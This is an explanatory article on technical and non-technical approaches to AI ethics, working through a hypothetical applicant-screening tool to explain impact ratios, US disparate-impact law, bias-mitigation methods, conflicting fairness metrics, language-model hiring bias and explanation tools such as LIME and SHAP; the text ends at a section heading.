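# Technical and non-technical approaches to AI ethics: what bias-mitigation tools, guidelines, standards, audits and laws can and cannot do

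## What are technical and non-technical approaches to AI ethics?

AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence, and the practical work of making AI systems meet those standards. Much of it concerns programs that rank job applicants, score borrowers or pick out patients for extra care. Such programs can disadvantage people by race or sex, produce results without a usable explanation, or make mistakes for which nobody is answerable. For example, many American workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners, which can reject qualified people for reasons that not even the employer can explain, as Burrows argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

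Approaches to making such systems ethical fall into two broad groups, technical and non-technical. A technical approach uses software to change or inspect data, a model or its outputs for an ethical purpose. The model is the part of the system that has learned from past examples to turn an input, such as a CV, into an output, such as a score. Engineers and data scientists do most of this work. They consider it finished when the software returns the result they wanted, such as a gap between two groups that has shrunk below a target, or a list of the factors that drove a score.

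A non-technical approach works on the people and organisations around the system, through principles, organisational processes, standards, audits or laws. Managers, professional bodies, auditors, legislators and regulators carry out this work, and it ends at different points. A company may be finished when it has published a code of ethics, and an auditor may be finished when the report is submitted, but a legal duty lasts as long as the employer uses the tool.

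| Instrument | What it changes or inspects | Who acts | What counts as finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-mitigation software | Changes training data, the model or its outputs | Engineers | A measured gap between groups falls to a chosen level |
| Explanation tools | Inspect how a model arrives at its outputs | Engineers, sometimes reviewers | A readable account of what drove an output |
| Principles | Change an organisation's stated commitments | Companies, governments, expert groups | A published statement |
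| Standards | Change procedures and test methods | Standards bodies, then the organisations that adopt them | Documented conformity with a specification |
| Audits | Inspect a system or organisation against stated criteria | Internal or outside auditors | A reported finding |
| Laws | Change legal duties | Legislators, regulators, courts | A duty in force, with a penalty for breach |

The first two instruments are technical and the other four are not. Principles and standards are easy to confuse because both are documents. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, distinguish them by whether they come with a way to assess compliance. A code of ethics sets out what organisations should do, while a certification scheme or quality mark also has criteria for judging whether they did it, and usually an audit to check.

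### A short history

From about 2016, companies, governments and professional bodies began to publish statements that AI should be fair, transparent, accountable and under human control. In 2018 the European Commission was resisting calls for new AI legislation, partly because its data protection law had only just taken effect. That June it set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) and asked it for ethics guidelines, as Smuha recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The group's first text, the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (December 2018), distinguishes the two approaches in a chapter on "Technical and Non-Technical Methods". The draft received more than 500 comments. The final version, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises, has seven requirements,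 including human oversight, transparency and non-discrimination. In July 2020 the group added a self-assessment checklist for developers.

In 2018 IBM released AI Fairness 360, an open-source package of fairness measures and bias-mitigation methods. Google and Microsoft released their own tools within about two years. The two main academic conferences in the field, AIES and FAccT, also date from 2018, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) counted 1,775 papers in their proceedings by July 2025. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) combined web searches with published surveys, as a practitioner looking for help might, and found 57 candidate toolkits available by mid-2021. Some were code, and others were worksheets or group exercises.

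Binding rules written for AI came later. New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, since July 2023, and the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that EU lawmakers borrowed the Act's design from product safety rules. Makers of high-risk systems must show that they conform. One way is to follow harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from European standards bodies that bring a legal presumption of compliance. Discrimination law is much older. The US Civil Rights Act dates from 1964, and in Burrows's view its central test for any screening device, whether it measures what the job requires, applies perfectly well to a machine-scored CV.

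### An applicant-screening tool

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications for one kind of job and buys a tool that reads each CV and selects some applicants for interview. Half the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. The groups differ by a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as sex or race, so each is a protected group.

In group A, 500 of the 1,000 applicants are qualified for the job, compared with 300 of the 1,000 in group B. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the tool is meant to predict, which here is being qualified, so the base rates are 50% and 30%. The example assumes we know who is qualified, though a real employer never knows this for certain. It doesn't specify why the rates differ, but possible causes include unequal schooling and a job advertisement that reached the two groups through different channels.

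Now let the tool be perfect: it passes every qualified applicant and nobody else. Two more quantities follow.

- The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool passes. For A it is 500 / 1,000 = 50%, and for B it is 300 / 1,000 = 30%.
- The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. For B it is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6.

Four US enforcement agencies have had a rule of thumb for that ratio since 1978, when they adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this four-fifths rule, the agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure works to one group's disadvantage (EEOC, 2024). The tool made no mistakes, but its ratio of 0.6 is well below that threshold. This suggests that fairness metrics, the formulas that compare a system's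 outcomes or errors between groups, can conflict.

The guidelines do not treat 0.8 as a strict cutoff in either direction. If only ten people from each group had applied, and the tool had passed five from A and three from B, the ratio would again be 0.6. But a gap of two people could easily be due to chance, and the agencies may disregard differences that rest on small numbers and are not statistically significant. They may also disregard a low ratio if a special recruiting drive has brought in an unusual pool of applicants. They may also find adverse impact when the ratio is above 0.8. If 1,000 people from each group had applied, and the tool had passed 500 from A and 430 from B, the ratio would be 0.86. But chance alone would produce a gap that large only about twice in a thousand tries, so the agencies may still find adverse impact if the difference also matters in practice.

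The ratio does not settle a lawsuit either. American courts use the term disparate impact when a practice looks neutral but falls harder on one group. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department, sets out the three steps of such a claim. The person suing must first show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the person suing can still win by proving that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. In the invented case, the ratio of 0.6 would help a rejected applicant at the first step, and the employer would reply at the second that the tool picks exactly the people who can do the job.

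The guidelines may not last. The same opinion, dated June 2026, concludes that they are unconstitutional because they allow for liability based on unequal effects alone and so push employers towards race-based decisions. The guidelines were still in effect when the opinion appeared. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw them. The agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but it had not issued a final rule when the National Law Review described the plan. Even if the guidelines are withdrawn, New York City's audit rules would still use impact ratios.

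### Where the division blurs

The distinction between technical and non-technical approaches is convenient but imprecise. An engineer asked to remove bias from a tool that screens job applicants must first choose which groups to compare, which fairness metric to apply, how small a gap between groups is acceptable, and how much accuracy to give up to achieve it. These choices are judgements about what the employer owes applicants, although they look like technical settings once they are entered into the software.

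Toolkits also reflect choices like these. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* closely examined 27 kits and found that most presented ethics as technical work for individual practitioners, even when they called for a wider range of people to take part. Few offered help with the office politics of raising an ethical problem. *From technology to democracy* (2026) discusses a related worry that AI ethics may hand questions of public value to experts and self-regulating companies.

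Technical measurements also depend on non-technical rules. An auditor cannot report an impact ratio without records of how many people in each group applied and how many were selected. The federal guidelines tell employers to keep records by race, sex and ethnic group. If an employer has kept none and a group is under-represented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records. The four-fifths rule combines law and calculation, since officials chose the threshold that a spreadsheet can apply.

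Researchers disagree about whether bias is a technical or a non-technical problem. In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) statistically analysed the topics in 6,520 article abstracts and found two main conceptions of bias, a technical one concerned with how well an algorithm performs and one they call sociotechnical, concerned with the social and ethical consequences of its design. Some of the literature treats bias as a statistical parameter to tune rather than a fault. In *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) classify problems rather than tools. They put a model's own reliability in one layer and questions of rights and responsibility that modifying a single model cannot resolve in another. They place bias in a layer between the two because it harms people outside the system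 even when its cause lies in the training data.

### From principle to consequence

Instruments this different need a common basis for comparison. A useful one is the path from an ideal to what happens to an actual applicant, which has five steps: principle, requirement, measurement, decision and consequence.

For the screening tool, the principle might be that hiring should be fair to both groups, which is too general to act on. A requirement gives a specific person a task. For example, the head of recruitment must check the impact ratio every quarter and either justify or correct any value below 0.8. The measurement is the calculation that returns 0.6. The decision that follows could be to keep the tool because it finds qualified people, to change it, or to stop using it. The consequence is whatever results from that decision or from ignoring the requirement. A rejected applicant might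 get a second look, the vendor might lose the contract, a regulator might fine the employer, or nothing might happen.

Published principles supply the first link and sometimes a little of the second. Standards turn principles into requirements and often specify how to take the measurement. Bias-mitigation software measures the gap and can alter the tool once someone has decided to do so. Explanation tools give whoever decides a different kind of measurement, an account of what seems to have driven a score. An auditor compares measurements with requirements and reports the result, usually to people who can ignore it. Laws can impose requirements and attach consequences, and some, like New York City's, also prescribe what to measure. None of the six supplies the decision to alter the tool, which someone with authority over it has to make unless a court or regulator does.

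## What can bias-mitigation software fix?

Bias-mitigation software can shrink a gap between groups, often cheaply, once someone has decided which gap to measure. Measurement alone can help an employer find a disparity that isn't visible in an overall accuracy figure. But when base rates differ between groups, it is mathematically impossible for a tool that makes mistakes to close every gap that somebody might reasonably care about.

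Two free software packages contain most of the standard methods. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduced IBM's package, usually called AIF360, with nine mitigation algorithms and more than 70 metrics. The other, Fairlearn, began at Microsoft in 2018 and became an independent community project in 2021. *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023) describes the package's basic measuring tool, which needs three columns of data: each person's true outcome, the model's prediction and the person's group. It calculates the engineer's chosen metric separately for each group. For the applicant-screening tool, a few lines of code would turn 2,000 rows into a small table of selection rates for groups A and B.

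### Three places to intervene

The methods in both packages change the training data, the training process or the finished model's outputs. The choice often depends on what the user has access to. The vendor of a screening tool can change all three, but an employer that receives only the scores can change only how it uses them.

Deleting the column that records sex or race often fails to remove bias from the data, because other columns can act as proxies, or stand-ins, for the deleted one. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained models with and without the column for sex. On US census data, where the task was to predict who earns a high income, the gap between men and women in favourable predictions was 16.5 percentage points with the column and 16.7 without it. On Dutch census data, deleting the column reduced the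 gap from 34.9 points to 17.9. One of the remaining columns in the US data records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so a model can still infer sex from it.

Kamiran and Calders recommend other methods, including reweighing, which AIF360 also offers. Reweighing gives each person in the training data a weight that sets how much that example counts. Suppose the vendor trains the screening tool on 2,000 past applicants with the same make-up as the 2,000 in the running example. Each record carries a label, the outcome the model should learn to predict, which here is qualified or unqualified. The weight for each combination of group and label is

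weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

where P means a share of the training data. The top of the fraction is the share that the combination would have if group and label were unrelated. The bottom is the share it really has. Half the applicants are in each group, and 800 of the 2,000, or 40%, are qualified.

| Group and label | People | Share if unrelated | Real share | Weight | Weighted count |
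|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, qualified | 500 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 400 |
| A, unqualified | 500 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 600 |
| B, qualified | 300 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.33 | 400 |
| B, unqualified | 700 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 600 |

With the weights applied, 40% of each group counts as qualified, and nobody's record has changed. A blunter method in the same paper, called massaging, reaches the same totals by changing labels. Here it would mark 100 borderline people in B as qualified and 100 in A as unqualified. The finished model may still select the groups at different rates after weighting. The weights balance only the totals, so a line on a CV that predicts success and is more common in group A will still raise A's scores. New applicants also have no weights attached to them when the model scores them.

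Reweighing treats the difference between 50% and 30% as an error to remove. That makes sense if the labels record the opinions of past recruiters who undervalued group B. But if the labels are right, the vendor is training the tool on an inaccurate picture of both groups. The formula is the same in both cases, so somebody who knows where the labels came from has to decide which one applies.

Both packages include adversarial debiasing, a method applied during training. It trains two neural networks together. One predicts whether an applicant is qualified, and the other, the adversary, predicts the applicant's group from the first network's output. Training adjusts the first network to make its own predictions more accurate and the adversary's less accurate, so the first network's predictions carry less information about group membership. Fairlearn also lets the engineer set a limit, for example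 on the difference between the groups' rates of wrongful rejection, and an algorithm searches for the most accurate model within that limit.

Fairlearn's threshold optimiser changes how a model's scores are turned into decisions, without changing the model itself. It searches for a separate pass mark for each group that meets the chosen fairness condition with the smallest loss in performance. If everyone now needs 60 points to get an interview, the optimiser might set the mark at 62 for group A and 55 for group B. AIF360's version calculates a probability of switching each result, so two applicants with the same score and the same group can get different answers by chance. Methods like these suit an employer that can't retrain the tool it bought. But they require each applicant's group at the moment of decision, and employment law may forbid using it that way.

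### Fair by which metric?

The perfect tool of the running example made no mistakes. Real tools do, and three metrics describe them.

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified people that the tool passes.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people that it passes.
- Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of the people it passes who are qualified.

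Suppose the tool has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. In group A, it passes 400 of the 500 qualified applicants and 100 of the 500 unqualified ones, for a total of 500. In group B, it passes 240 of the 300 qualified applicants and 140 of the 700 unqualified ones, for a total of 380.

The tool is fair by one standard. In both groups, a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of passing and an unqualified applicant has a 20% chance, so the tool classifies 80% of the people in each group correctly. Fairness researchers call equal TPRs equal opportunity, and equal TPRs and FPRs together equalized odds. But the impact ratio is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76, which is below four-fifths. Precision also differs, at 400 / 500 = 0.80 in A and 240 / 380 = 0.63 in B. More than a third of the people from B who reach an interview are unqualified, compared with a fifth of those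 from A. An interviewer who notices this will have a reason to trust the tool less when it passes someone from B.

Can the vendor equalise precision as well? The metrics are tied together, and the link takes three lines to derive. In a group of N people with base rate p, the tool passes TPR × p × N qualified people and FPR × (1 − p) × N unqualified people. By the definition of precision, the number of unqualified people passed, divided by the number of qualified people passed, equals (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal and solving for the false positive rate gives

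FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

For group B, p is 0.3. To reach a precision of 0.80 while passing 80% of qualified people, the tool would need an FPR of (0.3 / 0.7) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8, or about 0.086, compared with 0.2 for group A. So if the two groups have equal precision and equal TPRs, their FPRs must differ. The table shows the results for group B under three aims, with group A unchanged.

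| What the employer equalises | People passed in B | TPR in B | FPR in B | Precision in B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR and FPR | 380 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| TPR and precision | 300 | 0.80 | 0.086 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Selection rates, in the best case | 500 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Equalising precision makes the impact ratio worse, since the tool then passes 80 fewer people from B. It is also hard to do, because a higher pass mark would turn away qualified people along with the unqualified. The tool would need better information about applicants from B. Equalising selection rates improves the impact ratio but limits precision for B, which has only 300 qualified applicants. Even if the tool found all of them, 200 of the 500 people it passed from B would be unqualified.

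Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of those who received it reoffended. Chouldechova checked the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County and found both claims correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white ones. With rates that far apart, a rating that is equally precise for both groups must produce some imbalance in errors.

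*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for tools that give a probability instead of a yes or no. The paper sets three conditions. First, scores should match outcomes within each group, so that, for example, about 70% of the people given a score of 70% turn out to be qualified. Second, qualified people should get the same average score in both groups. Third, so should unqualified people. No scoring method can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof holds however the scores are produced, so recruiters estimating each applicant's chances themselves would face the same limit.

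Even the two exceptions are limited. A perfect tool has a TPR of 1, an FPR of 0 and a precision of 1 in both groups, so those metrics no longer conflict, but its impact ratio in the running example is still 0.6. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all the criteria together, but not easy. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a tool that assigns everybody the same score, which meets all three of their fairness conditions but is useless.

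How much the conflict matters in practice depends on how much the base rates differ. If 45% of group B were qualified instead of 30%, the tool with equal error rates would have a precision of 0.77 in B against 0.80 in A, and the impact ratio would be 0.94. Few employers would worry about differences that small. When 50% of A and 30% of B are qualified, someone has to choose which measure to prioritize. A qualified applicant from B cares most about the TPR. The hiring manager who has to interview everyone on the list cares about precision, and an American regulator may look first at the impact ratio.

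### How well mitigation works, and at whose expense

Bellamy and colleagues at IBM tested their nine algorithms on three standard datasets. For race in the US census data, reweighing improved fairness with little loss of accuracy. Switching the outcomes of people near the pass mark improved fairness considerably but significantly reduced accuracy, and two methods aimed at error rates had little effect. When the researchers split the data differently, the fairness results varied far more than the accuracy results, especially on the smallest dataset, which covered 1,000 people. An employer with data on a few hundred past applicants is likely to see similar variation.

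*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 methods on eight prediction tasks. It counted each combination of method, task, model and metric as a scenario. Fairness improved significantly in 46% of scenarios, ranging from 24% to 59% depending on the fairness metric. Performance fell significantly in 53%, and both got worse in a quarter. The best single method outperformed the others in only 30% of scenarios. Picking one method without testing it is therefore risky, but an engineer can try several on the task at hand and discard those that fail.

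It may be simpler to train an ordinary model and adjust its outputs afterwards. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained more than 11,000 models on 11 tasks and looked for the best trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates, where neither can improve without hurting the other. In every case, they could reach those trade-offs by adjusting the outputs of the most accurate model, whatever its biases. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) reports a similar result from a narrower test on US census data. Decision rules applied to the probabilities from an ordinary statistical model clearly beat a method that builds fairness into training, judged on accuracy and disparate impact. If these results carry over to hiring, much of the complexity of more elaborate methods brings no benefit over a well-chosen pass mark. However, the law may not allow an employer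 to make adjustments that depend on each applicant's group.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared specialised fairness methods for image models with ordinary training on seven datasets, and found that a carefully tuned ordinary model could match or beat them. Randomly altering the training images, a standard technique not designed to reduce bias, improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets. Some disparities seem to come from poor modelling, and fixing those doesn't reduce accuracy.

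In most cases, bias mitigation does leave somebody worse off. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how eight methods affected each group separately, on tasks such as predicting income, creditworthiness and healthcare needs. The table gives averages over 32 combinations of task and model for one method of each type. The privileged group is the one the data have traditionally favoured, and a selection is any favourable prediction. The ratio divides one average selection rate by the other.

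| Method | Acts on | Selection rate, privileged | Selection rate, unprivileged | Ratio | TPR, privileged | TPR, unprivileged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.489 | 0.348 | 0.71 | 0.704 | 0.605 |
| Reweighing | Data | 0.446 | 0.385 | 0.86 | 0.646 | 0.661 |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training | 0.462 | 0.354 | 0.77 | 0.654 | 0.649 |
| Equalized odds processing | Outputs | 0.465 | 0.392 | 0.84 | 0.660 | 0.631 |

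This is the best case for the tools. Reweighing is a one-line formula, and on average it raised the impact ratio from well below four-fifths to above it. But the last two columns show that, among people who deserved a favourable result, about 58 fewer per 1,000 in the privileged group received one after reweighing, while about 56 more per 1,000 in the unprivileged group did. Adversarial debiasing nearly equalised the TPRs but hardly changed the unprivileged group's selection rate, so an employer concerned about the impact ratio would rank the methods differently from one concerned about equal opportunity.

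Earlier studies of image and language tasks found a worse pattern, known as levelling down, in which methods make groups more equal by serving the better-off group worse without helping the other. On tabular data, the methods do help the unprivileged group, but they also make results worse for the privileged group. Chen and colleagues also tried applying the newest of their eight methods to the unprivileged group alone. That kept the gains, left the privileged group's results unchanged and raised the overall selection rate by only about 0.01. A lender may be able to approve slightly more loans, but an employer with exactly 880 interview slots can't add more, so every extra applicant from B takes a slot from someone in A.

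*Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) found that methods aimed at one protected trait can worsen bias on another that the engineer left out. Checking each trait separately can also miss gaps between subgroups. Suppose the employer has 100 applicants in each of four subgroups, and the tool passes 50 younger and 30 older people from A, and 30 younger and 50 older people from B. The tool passes 80 of 200 applicants in each group and in each age band, so a check on either trait shows no gap. Yet younger applicants from B pass at only 0.6 times the rate of younger applicants from A. Checking every combination of traits would reveal such gaps, but the subgroups soon become too small for reliable statistics.

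The benchmarks are limited evidence of whether the gains will hold on new data. Researchers normally test a method on a randomly held-back part of the same dataset, which shows how it performs on different people from the same time and place. The US census data in most of these studies date from 1994, and none of the five datasets in the 2022 and 2025 benchmarks is about hiring. Applicant pools also change, so a mitigation that worked one year needs to be measured again the next. If a better-targeted advertisement raised the share of qualified applicants in B from 30% to 40%, the tool with equal error rates would pass 440 people from B, and its impact ratio would rise from 0.76 to 0.88 with no change to the software. If the share fell to 20%, the ratio would drop to 0.64.

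### Toolkits in practice

Choosing among 70 metrics in a software package is difficult. IBM's team learned this early, when it showed people mock-ups of an online demonstration that required them to select a dataset, one or two protected traits and up to five metrics. Even people familiar with AI found it overwhelming, so the team reduced the choices.

Engineers have had the same difficulty. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found confusion about the basics in interviews from 2021 onwards. For instance, Lee and Singh reported in 2021 that people who wanted to use fairness toolkits often could not tell disparate impact from equal opportunity. For the screening tool, the first measure gives an impact ratio of 0.76, which looks like a problem, while the second compares two TPRs of 0.8, which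 look fine.

Practitioners who use fairness toolkits still make some of the mistakes the toolkits exist to prevent. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), participants who regarded sex as a sensitive trait tried to remove bias by dropping or ignoring it, the approach that left the US census gap unchanged. Balayn and colleagues reported in 2023 that many practitioners ran every metric in the toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then tried to justify a model with the ones they had picked. Because the metrics conflict, someone who runs enough of them will often find one that looks good. Even an engineer acting in good faith can be reassured by a report with twelve green numbers and three red ones if they don't know that one of the red ones is the metric that matters for hiring.

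Practice has improved since about 2023. Before then, many participants in studies of practitioners had never used a fairness toolkit, or even heard of one. In more recent studies, practitioners use AIF360, Fairlearn and similar tools in their daily work and adapt them to their own systems. Some companies have set up procedures for fairness testing, and some teams now look for bias while they are still defining the problem. Some developers now test routinely when their employers support them in learning how.

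Knowledge of bias-mitigation tools has not kept up with their use. More than 120 of the 161 studies found that even people responsible for this work often lack the necessary training, and interviews published in 2025 still found the same confusion between metrics. In regulated fields such as human resources, organisations often formally require fairness testing without assigning anyone who knows how to do it. Of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they provide a good deal of evidence about what practitioners report doing but very little about whether applicants, borrowers or patients got fairer results.

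Fairlearn's maintainers say that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system or guarantee that it is fair, because unfairness has many sources, some of them social. They see the package as a way to find harms and compare remedies, and they add that the right conclusion may sometimes be to argue against deploying the system at all.

### Language models

Most of these methods assume a model that takes a table of facts about each person and returns a yes, a no or a score. But an employer can now paste a CV into a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, and ask whether to interview the applicant. The model's developer controls the training, so the easiest thing for the employer to change is the prompt, the written instructions that go in with the CV.

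Prompting looks weak in direct comparisons with traditional methods. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared the two on real tabular data, and the traditional methods consistently did better. The language-model methods work mainly through the wording of the prompt and the choice of solved examples in it. Further training of the language models, known as fine-tuning, brought only limited gains over the traditional methods. The study also found that balanced test sets can make the language-model methods look fairer than they are, which is a reason to be wary of a vendor's own test results.

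Asking a language model about its views on race or sex is also a weak test, because a model can answer direct questions without showing bias and still favour one group in a decision. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted an indirect method that psychologists use because people who sincerely reject a stereotype may still link the words involved more quickly. The researchers gave eight models, all trained to avoid open prejudice, lists of words to pair with names or terms for different groups. The pairings followed familiar stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. When the models then had to choose between two people for a role, their choices often followed the same stereotypes.

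Hiring experiments show that a model can seem fair in a simple test and still be biased under realistic conditions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave CVs to several commercial and open models. In a simple test, telling the models not to discriminate seemed to work. But when the prompt also included realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. The gaps favoured black over white candidates and women over men, the reverse of what many people would expect. An employer that guesses the direction of the bias and writes a prompt to counter it could therefore make the bias worse.

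Karvonen and Marks got better results by changing the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while it reads a CV. They found directions in those numbers that track race and gender, and neutralised them each time the model ran. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in every setting they tried, and usually below 1%, with little loss in the model's general performance. The models they tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may respond differently to both prompts and internal edits. The technique also requires access to the model's internals, which employers don't have if they can only use a commercial model through its provider's website or programming interface. They can only change the prompt or adjust the decisions afterwards.

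## What can explanation tools show?

An explanation tool can show which facts about an applicant raised or lowered a score. This can expose faults that accuracy figures don't show, such as a heavy reliance on postcodes. The tool doesn't settle whether postcodes should count, and people often read more into an explanation than it contains.

One way to get an explanation is to build a model simple enough to read. If a points system gives two points for each year of experience and three for a relevant qualification, anyone can add up the points and check the result. A generalized additive model (GAM) is more flexible. It learns a separate curve for each feature (an input such as years of experience) and adds up their values. A recruiter can look at the curve for experience and see how much a tenth year adds to a candidate's score.

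The other way is to keep a complicated model and add an explanation afterwards. Researchers call such a model a black box if people can't follow its calculations or its owner keeps them secret. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools, change a black box's inputs and record how its output changes. They can do this without access to the model's internals, as long as they can run it many times.

### LIME: a simple model near one case

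*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near a single case. The software takes five steps to explain one applicant's score.

1. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, for example with less experience or a different postcode.
2. It runs the black box on every copy and records the scores.
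3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the real applicant.
4. It fits a simple model to the weighted results, usually a sum of a few features.
5. It reports how much each feature counts in that simple model.

With text, LIME instead removes words and puts them back to see how the model's probabilities change. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a model that sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 92.4% accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied on a quirk of the dataset and would fail on documents from elsewhere, a flaw that a developer who looked only at the accuracy would have missed.

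### SHAP: sharing out the credit

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a formula from game theory for dividing winnings fairly among players who cooperate. The features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. The credit for feature i is

credit(i) = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

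Here n is the number of features, S is any set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when the model is given only the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second bracket is what i adds to the score when it joins S. The credit for i is therefore the average amount it adds across all orderings.

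Suppose the screening tool uses only experience and postcode. One applicant's score is 0.30 with neither feature, 0.50 with experience alone, 0.40 with postcode alone and 0.80 with both.

| Order | Experience adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Experience first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Postcode first | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The two credits add up to 0.50, exactly the rise from 0.30 to 0.80. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) points out that LIME doesn't guarantee such a match.

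Most models can't run with a blank input, so the software fills the gap with values from other applicants and averages the scores. An exact calculation also needs a score for every possible set of features, and 20 features make more than a million sets, so SHAP usually approximates. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the general-purpose approximation assumes that features are independent. Postcode and school are related, so the software may score combinations that no real applicant has.

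Even exact credits are easy to misread. Experience alone adds 0.20 and postcode alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.20 appears only when the model has both, and SHAP splits it equally, so postcode gets a credit of 0.20. Without her postcode, the applicant would have scored 0.50, not the 0.60 she might infer from that credit. *InstaSHAP* (2025) suggests training a GAM on the same data as a check. If the GAM matches the black box's accuracy, SHAP's results are generally trustworthy for that dataset. If it is less accurate, the features probably combine in ways that one number per feature can't show.

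### Is the postcode a problem?

The employer now knows that postcode added 0.20 to this applicant's score. To find out whether postcode is a proxy for race, the employer needs to know where members of each group live, which the SHAP calculation does not include. A readable model has the same limitation. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) describes a GAM that shows no effect of race because the learning algorithm has moved the racial bias into zip code, where a reader may not recognise it.

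The credits also don't show whether using postcode is justified. It might be if the job starts at five in the morning and people who live nearby are more punctual. The employer would need evidence for that, and would also have to consider whether it could ask applicants if they can arrive by five instead.

### When explanations disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, and 21 of them had run into this. The interviewees said two explanations disagreed when they differed over which features mattered most, the order of their importance, or the direction of their effects.

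The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement tended to be stronger on credit data with 20 features, and it was severe for text. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images.

Part of the reason is that the methods measure different things, so their figures can differ and still all be correct. In the two-feature example, removing each feature from the full record gives 0.40 for experience and 0.30 for postcode, while adding each one to an empty record gives 0.20 and 0.10.

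Krishna and colleagues also showed about two dozen people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. An employer could therefore pick whichever method ranks postcode lowest. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, although two methods can agree and both be wrong. Researchers have also shown that people can keep a model's bias from showing up in its explanations.

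### What users make of the displays

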